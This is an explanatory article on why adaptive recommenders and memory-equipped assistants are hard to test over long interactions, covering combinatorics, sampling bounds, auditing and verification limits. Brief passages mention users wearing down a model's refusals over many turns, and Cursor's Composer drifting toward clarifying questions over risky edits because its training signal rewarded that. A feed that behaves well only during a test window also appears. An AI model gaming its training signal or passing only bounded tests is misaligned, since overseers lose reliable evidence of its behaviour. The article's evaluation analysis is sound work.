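# Testing Personalised AI Systems That Adapt to Their Users Over Long Interactions

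## Systems that adapt to each user, and what testing them means

A personalised AI system uses what it has recorded about a person to choose what to show or tell them next. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which selects and orders the posts, videos or products in a feed. A newer kind is the chat assistant with memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation into the next. Both are *adaptive systems*, meaning that their response to the same input depends on their earlier interactions with the user. Two people who open the same app at the same time see different things, and one person who asks an assistant the same question in March and in June may get two different answers.

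Engineers usually test software by giving it an input and checking the output. With an adaptive system, that check covers only one user at one moment. Much of what worries people about feeds and assistants, such as narrowing interests or growing dependence, takes weeks or months to develop.

### One reader and her feed

A news app shows a woman a story about a burglary in her town, and she taps it. The app records the tap, raises its estimate of how much she likes crime stories, and uses the new estimate to pick the next item. When she skips a piece on the city budget, the app lowers its estimate of how much she likes local politics. Large platforms do the same. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the feed code that X published in 2026 ranks posts by the probability that the user will engage with them, which a model predicts from that user's past likes, replies and shares.

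A recommender that only repeated what had worked would never detect that a reader also likes cycling, so designers make it mix items of uncertain appeal ("exploration") with safe choices ("exploitation"). *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) points out that platforms often set one level of exploration for everyone, regardless of each user's appetite for novelty.

Meanwhile the reader changes too. After two weeks of burglary stories, she may think her town more dangerous than she used to and tap on crime stories more often. At least one good experiment has tested whether feeds change people's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the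 algorithmic one ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who stayed. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following afterwards.

That list of followed accounts is part of the *state*, which is everything the system or the user carries over from the past that affects what happens next. In the news app, the state includes the record of taps and the estimates of what the reader likes, as well as her tastes, her opinions and how safe she feels at night. The company can look up its estimates in a database, but it can only guess at her opinions from what she does, and two readers may tap on the same burglary story for different reasons.

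A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of system outputs, user responses and resulting states over time. In the app's case, a burglary story, a tap and a higher estimate might be followed by a budget story, a skip and a lower estimate, and the sequence continues for as long as the reader keeps the app. The *horizon* of a test is the number of steps, or the length of time, that the test covers. The reader and the app form a *closed loop*, because the app's outputs change her behaviour and her behaviour changes the app's later outputs. A forecasting program that updates itself on each day's temperatures also adapts, but it does not form a closed loop because its forecasts do not affect the weather.

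Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, put this into mathematics as two linked systems. Each side has a state $x$, and a rule $f$ turns the present state into the next one:

$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$

Here $u_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $w_t$ stands for chance and outside events. A second rule, $y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)$, produces the output, which is all that the other side sees. The app outputs a story, which is the reader's input, and the reader outputs a tap, which is the app's next input.

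Their worked example concerns a viewer of recommended videos whose state is her attention span. At each step, half of her old attention span remains and the quality $q$ of the video adds to it, so $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + q_t$. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span, $q_t x_t$. If quality stays at 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then halves the quality, her watch time drops to 1 on the first poor video. Her attention span then shrinks to 1.5, then 1.25, and on towards 1, so her watch time falls towards 0.5. A test with a horizon of one video would therefore put the loss at a half, although the long-run loss is three quarters.

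### Frozen systems and three levels of persistence

Most methods for testing AI models were developed for simpler, *frozen* systems, which answer the same input in the same way for everyone at any time. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so strictly speaking, only the probability of each answer stays the same.) The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarises the usual life of such a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Testers rely on the freezing because it means the model they examined is the model people use, at least until the next official update.

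*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts adaptive systems into levels by how the adaptation persists. In its notation, a system draws its output from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is the system's internal state. In a frozen system $z$ is fixed, so the distribution varies only with the input. The levels differ in what stores the changes to $z$ when a system adapts.

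The shortest-lived adaptation lasts for a single session. A chat assistant takes the whole conversation so far as its input, so a user who asks for metric units at the start keeps getting them until she opens a new chat. Even adaptation this brief may need its own kind of test. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current language models lose accuracy over very long inputs, and that some users get a model to drop its refusals over many turns.

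At the next level, the system writes information to a store outside the model and reads it back in later sessions. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an example in which a user asks what to buy in order to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it uses the make of the camera, housing and flashes from earlier chats to recommend a particular trigger. The wording of the question and the underlying model are the same in both cases. Testing only the version without memory would show little about the answer the user gets with it.

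The third level changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that are set during training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into a training signal, adjusts the parameters and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

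Feeds can also adapt at this level, and faster. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that serves over 400 million users and receives updated parameters in real time. When all users share one set of parameters, each user's trajectory also depends a little on what the others do.

The third level is the hardest to test in one respect. Someone can delete a stored memory that causes trouble, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from a model's parameters, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses. However, Composer is one model for everybody, so Cursor can run a set of tests on each new version before release. With memory, by contrast, every user has a system in a different state. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after each step of adaptation ideal,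 but conclude that it is infeasible where adaptation is frequent and differs from user to user.

Even for Composer, the tests before each release were not enough. At one point the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the training signal did not penalise it for code it had not written. Programmers often want such questions, but the falling share of edits was a problem. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and corrected it by changing the training signal.

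### What a test can be a test of

Three kinds of test are common in work on these systems. In a pre-release test, the developer or an outside institute runs chosen inputs through the version about to ship and scores the outputs.

In an outside audit, researchers with no access to the company's internals test the live service, often through *sockpuppet accounts*, which they run automatically to see what the platform shows. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), for example, used 64 of these accounts, and a language model decided how each one should react to each video.

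An *A/B test* assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares the outcomes. Engineers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, used one to test a feed that recycles items the ranking model had scored highly but users had never seen. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the number of product categories users discovered rose by 3.47%. A/B tests typically run for three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of specialists from 15 online platforms.

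Tests of the same kind can assess different things. A test may assess a single output, such as whether a reply is accurate or a video is suitable for a child. It may assess the pattern of a whole trajectory, such as whether the feed grew narrower over a month. Or it may assess the effect on the person, such as whether they are better informed, lonelier or much the same after that month.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, draw nearly the same distinctions for chat assistants, separating the system's behaviour, the pattern of use and the outcome for the user. For example, an assistant may keep endorsing a user's view of a quarrel, the user may come back for advice more and more often, and she may find her friends less satisfying than before. Observing the first two does not prove the third.

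A system's outputs can each be acceptable and still have the wrong effect together. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. A reviewer would probably have approved any one of these videos, but late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who received the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

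Luo and colleagues attribute the rise in use to the recommender. It had been showing some users very little celebrity content, so it had almost no data on whether they wanted any until the reminders supplied it. These users responded well to the celebrities, and the feed then gave more weight to related videos. The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the mechanism, though plausible, is inferred from the platform's logs. Even the 14.75% figure describes the trajectory rather than the effect on people, since time spent in an app at 3 a.m. is only indirect evidence of how much sleep they lost.

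Some platforms already have rules for patterns of content as well as for single items. With an advisory committee, YouTube drew up categories of video that it considers "innocuous in a single view" but possibly harmful to some young viewers in repetition. The categories in YouTube's *A Balanced Content Experience* include videos that idealise certain body weights and videos that show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube now limits repeated recommendations of such videos to teenagers. Similarly, harm under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* includes the "cumulative harm" that may arise when a person repeatedly encounters a kind of content, including as a result of a service's algorithms.

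A pattern is not necessarily a harm, because people often go to an assistant wanting to change. Someone who grows more confident over fifty conversations may have got what they wanted. Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who alleges harm to name the adverse outcome and show how it is connected to use of the system. They also warn that a program simulating a distressed user cannot establish that real users are distressed. Evidence for claims about people has to come from real people, and it is slow and expensive to collect.

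Testing single outputs takes comparatively little effort, but running more of these tests in longer sequences has two limits. The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, so a test plan can try only a tiny fraction of them. Every test also has to stop at some point, so it can't measure how the system and the user continue to change each other afterwards.

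## Why the number of possible interaction histories outgrows any test plan

Suppose the news app has ten stories to choose from at each step, and the reader either clicks or skips. One step can then go 10 × 2 = 20 ways. Any of the 20 can follow any other, so there are 400 possible histories after two steps and 8,000 after three. In general, with $A$ possible outputs and $R$ possible responses per step, the number of histories of length $T$ is

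$(A \times R)^T$

Twenty steps, which take a few minutes of scrolling, give $20^{20}$ histories, or about $10^{26}$. Testing a million of them every second would take more than three trillion years. Real feeds choose from far more than ten items, and the user of a chat assistant can type anything.

Many of these histories may leave the app in the same state, in which case a tester who tries one of them learns how the app will behave after all of them. Suppose an app stores only how often each of the 20 kinds of event has occurred, not their order. A history then reduces to 20 counts that add up to 20. Each set of counts can be drawn as a row of 20 marks, one per step, with 19 dividers separating the kinds of event. The marks and dividers fill 39 places, and choosing 19 of those places for the dividers fixes every count. There are therefore $C(39,19)$ possible sets of counts, or about $7 \times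 10^{10}$, which the same machine would get through in 19 hours.

The number also falls if the app is fully predictable, always starting from the same state and never exploring at random. The history so far then determines the next story, so only the reader's responses branch, and 20 steps allow $2^{20}$ histories, about a million. Both savings run out as the horizon grows:

| Steps | All histories | Only the counts matter | Fully predictable app |
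|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 42,504 | 32 |
| 10 | $10^{13}$ | 20 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | $10^{26}$ | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | 1 million |
| 100 | $10^{130}$ | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ |

The count so far is for one reader. If the app also knows ten yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether she is under 18, there are 1,024 starting points and about $10^{29}$ histories. Readers also differ in ways the app does not know about. The same twenty clicks may bore one person and frighten another, and a test of the app's effect on people has to treat those as different cases.

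Users who share one set of parameters also affect one another. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) models a system that sends outputs to many users and, after some delay, retrains on their pooled actions. Two readers taking 20 steps each then have $20^{40}$ joint histories, about $10^{52}$. For a thousand readers, the number has more than 26,000 digits. Pooling can also reduce the number of distinct histories, because a system that receives only the total number of clicks from a thousand readers has just 1,001 possible inputs at each step. A personalised feed benefits less, since it keeps a record of each reader as well as the shared parameters.

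### Grouping inputs and covering combinations

Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either, and testers have long had methods for choosing a small set of cases to represent the rest. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to identify the assumptions behind these methods. It focuses on AI agents that keep memories and act over many steps, but most of its conclusions apply equally to a feed.

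The simplest method is to group inputs that the software ought to treat alike and try one from each group. Someone testing a tax calculator might try one income from each tax band. This works only if the software really does treat the inputs in each group alike. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing AI for automatic trains, Wiesbrock (2026) says testers should keep subdividing the groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that they can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

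With an adaptive system, two identical inputs can belong in different groups. A click on a burglary story may change little for a new reader and a great deal for one who has clicked on crime stories for two weeks. Richard and colleagues give a military example in which an agent proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force is committed. A tester who groups both as "reassignments" and samples only one may miss the dangerous one.

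To group histories soundly, testers would need to group those that lead to the same state, as in the example of the app that only counts. But an outside auditor cannot see the app's state, and nobody can directly observe the user's state.

Another method tests combinations of a few factors at a time. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises the agency's 1999–2004 studies of software failures. One or two factors caused most of the failures, and nearly all involved six or fewer. For instance, a program might crash only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, so any test with both conditions would expose the fault. Testers therefore build a *covering array*, a compact set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors (or three, or up to six) appears at least once. Four on/off settings have 16 combinations, but six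 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any two settings.

*TestifAI* (2026) describes testers who apply the method to deep learning systems by combining several disturbances of the input, and notes that they too assume most failures involve only a few factors.

In the news app, each of the 20 steps is a factor with 20 possible values. The 190 pairs of steps have 400 combinations each, or 76,000 in total, and a covering array would need at least 400 tests to cover them, which is manageable. But the tester controls only the clicks, and the app selects which stories appear, so most of the planned combinations may never come up.

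Gradual harms also break the assumption that failures involve only a few factors. Suppose the feed shows only crime stories once a reader has clicked on ten of them. That failure involves ten steps, so a plan that covers every combination of six steps is not guaranteed to trigger it. NIST's rule describes conventional software, where a particular condition triggers a particular bug, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a feed that narrows slightly with every click.

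### Covering the order of events

Covering arrays ignore order, which matters once a system has state. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) gives the example of a file system with a fault that appears only when a program tries to write past the end of a full file. One test writes from the last position, and another writes from the start, which fills the file. Both tests pass in that order, but in the reverse order, the test that writes from the last position tries to write to a full file and exposes the fault.

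Trying every order takes many tests, since six devices can be connected to a factory controller in 720 orders and ten in 3,628,800. But in the failure reports that NIST's engineers reviewed, failures usually depended on whether one event had happened before another, regardless of what came in between. The tests therefore only need to cover the possible orders of each small group of events. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* lists 10 tests that together contain every order of any three of six devices. Fourteen tests are enough for ten devices, and 44 for a hundred.

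Kuhn and colleagues extend the idea from single events to combinations of settings. With four on/off settings, there are 24 ways to choose two settings and fix their values, so there are $24^2 = 576$ possible series of two such combinations. They prove that a test plan covers all series of $s$ combinations exactly when it contains $s$ complete covering arrays, one after the other. Two arrays of six tests each therefore cover all 576 series in 12 tests. The number of tests grows linearly with the length of the series, even though the number of possible series grows exponentially.

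Covering every order of three events is probably the most useful of the classical methods for an assistant with memory, where a single early remark can change a much later answer. It would catch an assistant whose advice about medicines is bad only when the user has already mentioned a pregnancy. It is much less useful when the number of repetitions or the interval between events matters, because it does not cover every variation of these. For example, a recommender may weight recent clicks more heavily, so a crime story followed by forty cycling videos has a different effect from a crime story followed by one.

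### Scenarios and matched pairs

A tester can write a plausible scenario and check its outcome instead of covering combinations. *Scenario-based Automatic Testing of a Machine Learning Solution* applies this approach to OCE, a program that builds small applications from nearby devices and services and learns from its user's reactions.

In one scenario, Mary wants to book a meeting room. She can use text, voice or touch, and she prefers voice. In the first learning cycle, all three are available and the script gives voice as her ideal choice. In the second, voice is unavailable and she settles for text. In the evaluation, voice is back and the tester checks whether OCE proposes it again. Because OCE explores at random, a tool can run the scenario many times and average how closely the proposals match the expected one.

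The separation between a learning phase and an evaluation phase carries over well to feeds and assistants, since it tests what the system does with a given history. But the scenarios must resemble what users do, and the work on OCE does not cover how to choose representative ones. The choice is easier for makers of self-driving cars. Richard and colleagues explain that these makers can declare in advance the weather, road types and speeds a car is designed for, then sample scenarios from that range, but doubt that anyone could describe military operations so neatly. A tester of a general-purpose assistant faces much the same difficulty, because people use it for matters as different as tax returns and divorces.

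A tester can find out what one event did by running two histories that are identical except for that event. For example, two accounts follow the same script, except that one clicks on the burglary story and the other skips it, and the tester compares their feeds at the end. Switching each response in turn in one 20-step base history takes only 20 comparisons. The tester also doesn't need a "correct" feed to compare with, although Richard and colleagues class such evidence as indirect because it shows that the feeds differ but not which one is acceptable.

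The comparison assumes that the two accounts would have had the same experience if their clicks had matched. This may not be true if the feed explores at random, and small early differences can grow as each step affects the next. So the tester has to repeat each pair, and should also run pairs with no deliberate difference to see how far apart they drift by chance.

Changing one event at a time can also hide a cause. If any one of three clicks is enough to fill the feed with crime, removing any single click changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Even a clear effect holds only for the history in which it was tested. Automated search can help find the most revealing interactions, and auditors of live platforms have begun to use it.

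### Random sampling and the rule of three

The methods so far are meant to cover the possible histories. Random sampling instead estimates how often real users would run into a failure. The sample has to match real use for this estimate to be accurate, as Wiesbrock shows with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. A covering array also fails to match real use, because it includes rare combinations about as often as common ones.

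Suppose a tester draws $n$ trajectories at random from real use and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, each trajectory is clean with probability $1-p$, and all of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

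$p \approx 3/n$

By the statistical rule of three, if a tester samples n trajectories at random and none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trajectories without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. On a service with a million users, each with one trajectory of the kind tested, that is up to 1,000 people. Lowering the bound to ten people would take 300,000 trajectories without a failure.

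If some trajectories do fail, the tester must run enough trajectories to measure the failure rate. Wiesbrock gives the approximate requirement $n \geq (z/d)^2 \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate, $d$ is the margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of about one in a thousand to within half that rate takes about 15,400 trajectories.

None of these formulas includes the figure of $10^{26}$ histories. Random sampling remains feasible however many histories are possible because it supports only the weaker claim that failures are rare. But rare failures can still be concentrated in one group. If 1% of users are recovering from an eating disorder, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if the test finds no failures, the failure rate within that group could still be about one in ten.

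Adaptation also undermines the assumptions behind the sampling, including the assumption that trajectories are independent. Suppose the tester runs 3,000 trajectories in 30 daily batches, and a nightly update makes all the trajectories in a batch succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from one in a thousand to about one in ten.

Finding a suitable sample is harder. A company can draw on its logs, but those record how people behaved with the old version of the feed. In a closed loop, the new version will change their behaviour, so the correct proportions for the sample do not exist until after the release. A trajectory that shows no failures during the test may also fail later.

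### Audits that can change course

Most randomly sampled histories are ordinary ones where nothing goes wrong. In practice, auditors try a few cases, notice something odd, try more like it and stop when they feel they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it invalidates conventional significance tests. An auditor who recalculates such a test after every case, and is free to stop at any time, will eventually "detect" a fault in a system that has none.

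*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. It tests the hypothesis that the system has no *failure mode*, meaning no group of cases above a certain size on which its success rate falls below a threshold $q$. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each case, bets it on the system doing worse than $q$.

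Suppose the threshold is 90% and the auditor bets that the true success rate in some group is 70%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each success multiplies it by $0.7/0.9$, about 0.78. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.78 = 1$, so the auditor can expect no profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most one in 20, however the auditor picks the cases and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore report a failure mode with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four failures in nine cases would be enough to reach that level.

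Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without prior information about which they were. Across all the experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

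A failed audit is easier to interpret than a passed one. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows the system to be sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode.

The method assumes that the system's score on a case depends only on the case and on chance. This assumption fails if the auditor asks an assistant with memory fifty questions in a row, because the early questions can change the later answers. The auditor could instead count a whole interaction history on a fresh account as one case, and choose among scripts of user behaviour. This works only if the accounts don't influence one another and the company doesn't retrain the system during the audit. Each case also takes much longer, and twenty observations might mean running twenty accounts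 for a month each.

### What exact verification can settle

If designers have an exact description of a system, they can sometimes prove without running every history that none leads to a bad state. Computer scientists have studied how hard this is for *discrete-event systems*, which have a finite number of states and move between them when events occur. A *modular* system consists of several of these systems linked by shared events. One module might represent the recommender, one its memory and one the user.

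Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) proved in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* that checking whether such a system meets its specification is in general PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. Most experts believe no such method exists.

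Memory use stays small because the computer only has to track the current state of each module. For ten modules with ten states each, it stores ten values. But those values can combine in $10^{10}$ ways, and the computer may have to work through a large share of them, so the time required can grow exponentially.

*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) proves that several still harder questions are EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed to answer them can grow exponentially. One is whether an outside observer can eventually work out the system's state on at least some trajectories, a property called weak detectability. An auditor trying to infer a recommender's state from its outputs is in much the same position.

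Randomness can make verification harder still, and Nazarov and colleagues note that for random systems it is *undecidable* in some formalisms, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. A typical undecidable question is whether any sequence of actions, of whatever length, brings a random system whose state is partly hidden to a given goal with more than a given probability. For a feed, one might ask whether any pattern of clicks gives more than a 1% chance of ending up with nothing but violent videos. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is fixed and the number of states is finite, because a computer could in principle work through every history, but it would again face the $10^{26}$ histories counted earlier.

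These results concern methods that must work for every system of a given kind, including the most awkward ones, so they don't rule out checking a particular system. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) discusses another PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a modular system can always complete its tasks. It cites work in which ordinary computers checked several practical systems with 100 million states. Rohloff and Lafortune note that a central problem in their proof becomes solvable in polynomial time when the number of modules has a fixed limit. Designers can also deliberately keep a system checkable, for example by limiting an assistant's memory to a short list of permitted facts.

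A proof of this kind applies to the system as its designers described it. They can describe the memory store exactly, and perhaps the rules that filter a feed. But the user is also part of the loop, and any module that represents her is a guess about how she will behave.

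## What a test of fixed length can and cannot show

A tester who could run every possible month of the news app would know everything it can do in a month, but would still have to guess about the month after. How much this matters depends on the claim she wants to check. A month of observation could refute the claim that "the app never shows a child a gambling advert", but not the claim that "in the long run, the app gives local and national news equal space".

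### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a precise account of this difference. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a *property* as the set of sequences that satisfy some claim. A *safety property* forbids a bad event. If a sequence $\sigma$ lies outside the property $P$, then at some step $i$ the violation is already irreversible:

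$\sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the sequence, and $\beta$ is any continuation of those states. If the app shows a child a gambling advert at step 40, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement that it never show one.

A *liveness property* requires a good event to happen eventually. However badly a trajectory begins, some continuation would still satisfy the claim:

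$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$

where $\alpha$ is any finite beginning. An example is the claim that the feed always recovers, meaning that whenever it becomes narrow, it broadens again sooner or later. A feed that has been narrow for a year might broaden tomorrow, so the year does not refute the claim. A feed that has just broadened might narrow again next week and stay narrow, so one recovery does not prove the claim either.

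"Safety" is a technical term here, and a liveness property can concern harms that are just as serious. A finite run cannot prove a safety property, because a month without gambling adverts shows only that none appeared in that month, on that trajectory.

Many practical requirements combine a part that a finite run can refute with a part that it cannot. Consider a rule that when a user asks an assistant to forget something, it must eventually delete the memory and must not use it in the meantime. A single use of the memory before deletion shows that the assistant broke the rule, but no delay, however long, shows that it will never delete the memory. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle testers can always separate out the part that a finite run could refute, although for some requirements that part forbids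 nothing.

A finite test can likewise refute only some claims about quantities. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of how long a system takes to grant a request. A single six-second wait refutes the claim that the longest wait is at most five seconds. But no finite set of observations can refute a claim that the long-run average wait is at most, or at least, five seconds, because a finite number of waits has no effect on the average over an endless run. For example, if crime makes up 90% of the stories in a feed's first 1,000 steps and 10% after that, its overall share is 18% after 10,000 steps and 10.8% after 100,000, and it approaches 10%.

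Some definitions of fairness depend on exactly this kind of average. Nazarov and colleagues define *equal impact* as the requirement that the long-run average outcome $\bar{r}$ is the same for everyone in a group, whatever the starting conditions:

$\frac{y_i(1) + y_i(2) + \dots + y_i(n)}{n} \to \bar{r}$

where $y_i(n)$ is person $i$'s outcome at step $n$, and the arrow means that the average approaches $\bar{r}$ as $n$ grows. The average may not even exist. If a feed alternates between spells of pure crime and spells of no crime, and each spell is twice as long as the one before, the running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever. A tester who stopped at any point would still have a perfectly ordinary-looking number to report.

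### Two feeds that agree for T steps

Two invented news feeds illustrate the limits of a fixed-length test. Feed A always chooses stories by the same rule. Feed B counts the stories it has shown each user, follows Feed A's rule for the first $T$, and then shows only crime stories.

Up to step $T$, both feeds choose the same stories with the same probabilities, whatever the user does. Any score that a tester calculates from runs of $T$ steps or fewer therefore has the same probability distribution for both. If Feed A passes such a test 95% of the time, so does Feed B, and repeating the test will not help tell them apart. Bad behaviour during the test does not prove bad behaviour in the long run either, because a third feed could show only crime stories for $T$ steps and then behave like Feed A.

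Engineers have built something close to Feed B by accident. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after being powered continuously for 248 days. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow, and all the units would go into failsafe mode at once. A test that ran an aircraft normally for 247 days would have missed the failure. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, according to the notice quoted in HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*.

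Other late failures build up gradually. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, describes an air-defence system whose designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. A small error in how its computer converted clock time grew in proportion to how long the system had been on. After eight hours, the area in which the radar looked for an incoming missile was off by 55 metres. After about 20 hours, it was off by 137 metres, enough to lose the target. On 25 February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours was off by 687 metres and failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans.

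The Army had received Israeli data on the eight-hour error two weeks earlier. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system for that long, and they did not work out when it would stop tracking targets. A warning to users mentioned "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached the battery the day after the attack.

The eight-hour data were enough to predict the failure at 20 hours because engineers knew what caused the error and that it grew at a constant rate. Without that knowledge, they could not have ruled out an error that levelled off at 60 metres, which would have fitted the same data. A short test can therefore support a long-run prediction when people understand the mechanism well enough to extrapolate. There is no law nearly as dependable as clock arithmetic for predicting how a reader's tastes will change along with her feed.

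### Thirty short runs or one long one

If long runs are expensive, the obvious economy is to do many short ones. Whether this works depends on when the risk arises.

Suppose a harm occurs with probability 0.001 at every step, and testers always notice it. They will see it in a run of 100 steps with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. The probability that they won't see it in any of thirty such runs is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, the same as for a single run of 3,000 steps. When the risk is constant, only the total number of steps affects the chance of seeing the harm, so testers may as well do short runs, which they can carry out in parallel.

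Now suppose that there is no risk in the first 200 steps, and a risk of 0.001 at every step after that. Thirty runs of 100 steps never find the harm, and neither do thirty million. In general, let $h_t$ be the probability that the harm strikes at step $t$ if it has not struck before. The probability that $n$ independent runs of length $L$ all miss it is

$\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1-h_t)^n$

The formula contains no $h_t$ for any step after $L$, so increasing $n$ cannot compensate for a horizon that is too short.

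The opposite pattern is possible too. An assistant might be most likely to give a child unsuitable advice in the first 50 steps, before it has worked out the child's age. Long runs then waste most of their steps. The table gives the probability of missing the harm altogether for four ways of dividing 3,000 steps, with a risk of 0.001 at each risky step:

| Test plan | Risk at every step | Risk only after step 200 | Risk only in the first 50 steps |
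|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of 100 steps | 5% | 100% | 22% |
| 10 runs of 300 steps | 5% | 37% | 61% |
| 3 runs of 1,000 steps | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 1 run of 3,000 steps | 5% | 6% | 95% |

Many short runs can replace long ones only when the risk does not depend on the length of the history. Testers who do not know when a harm is likely should probably use a mix of short and long runs, because every plan in the table does badly against one pattern or the other.

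The rule of three has the same restriction: 3,000 clean trajectories of 100 steps put no limit on the failure rate at step 101.

In a real feed, the risk is more likely to depend on what has happened than on the number of steps. If it rises with each click on a crime story, a tester who clicks on every one may reach the dangerous states in an afternoon, while an ordinary reader takes months. This can make a short test much more useful, provided that the feed reacts to a hundred clicks in one afternoon as it would to a hundred spread over months, although the reader almost certainly reacts differently to the two.

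### Small differences and separate attractors

Testers could try to forecast late failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", in which an adaptive system goes through long interactions with scripted or simulated users. At regular intervals, testers pause its learning and measure what it can do and what it tends to do. They then train a *predictive monitor* on these measurements, a program that forecasts how a deployed system will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe two obstacles that could prevent this from working.

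One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states move apart exponentially, so that a gap of $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$

as long as it remains small. The growth rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If the gap doubles at each step, a difference of one millionth grows to about one after 20 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range, although meteorologists know the equations well.

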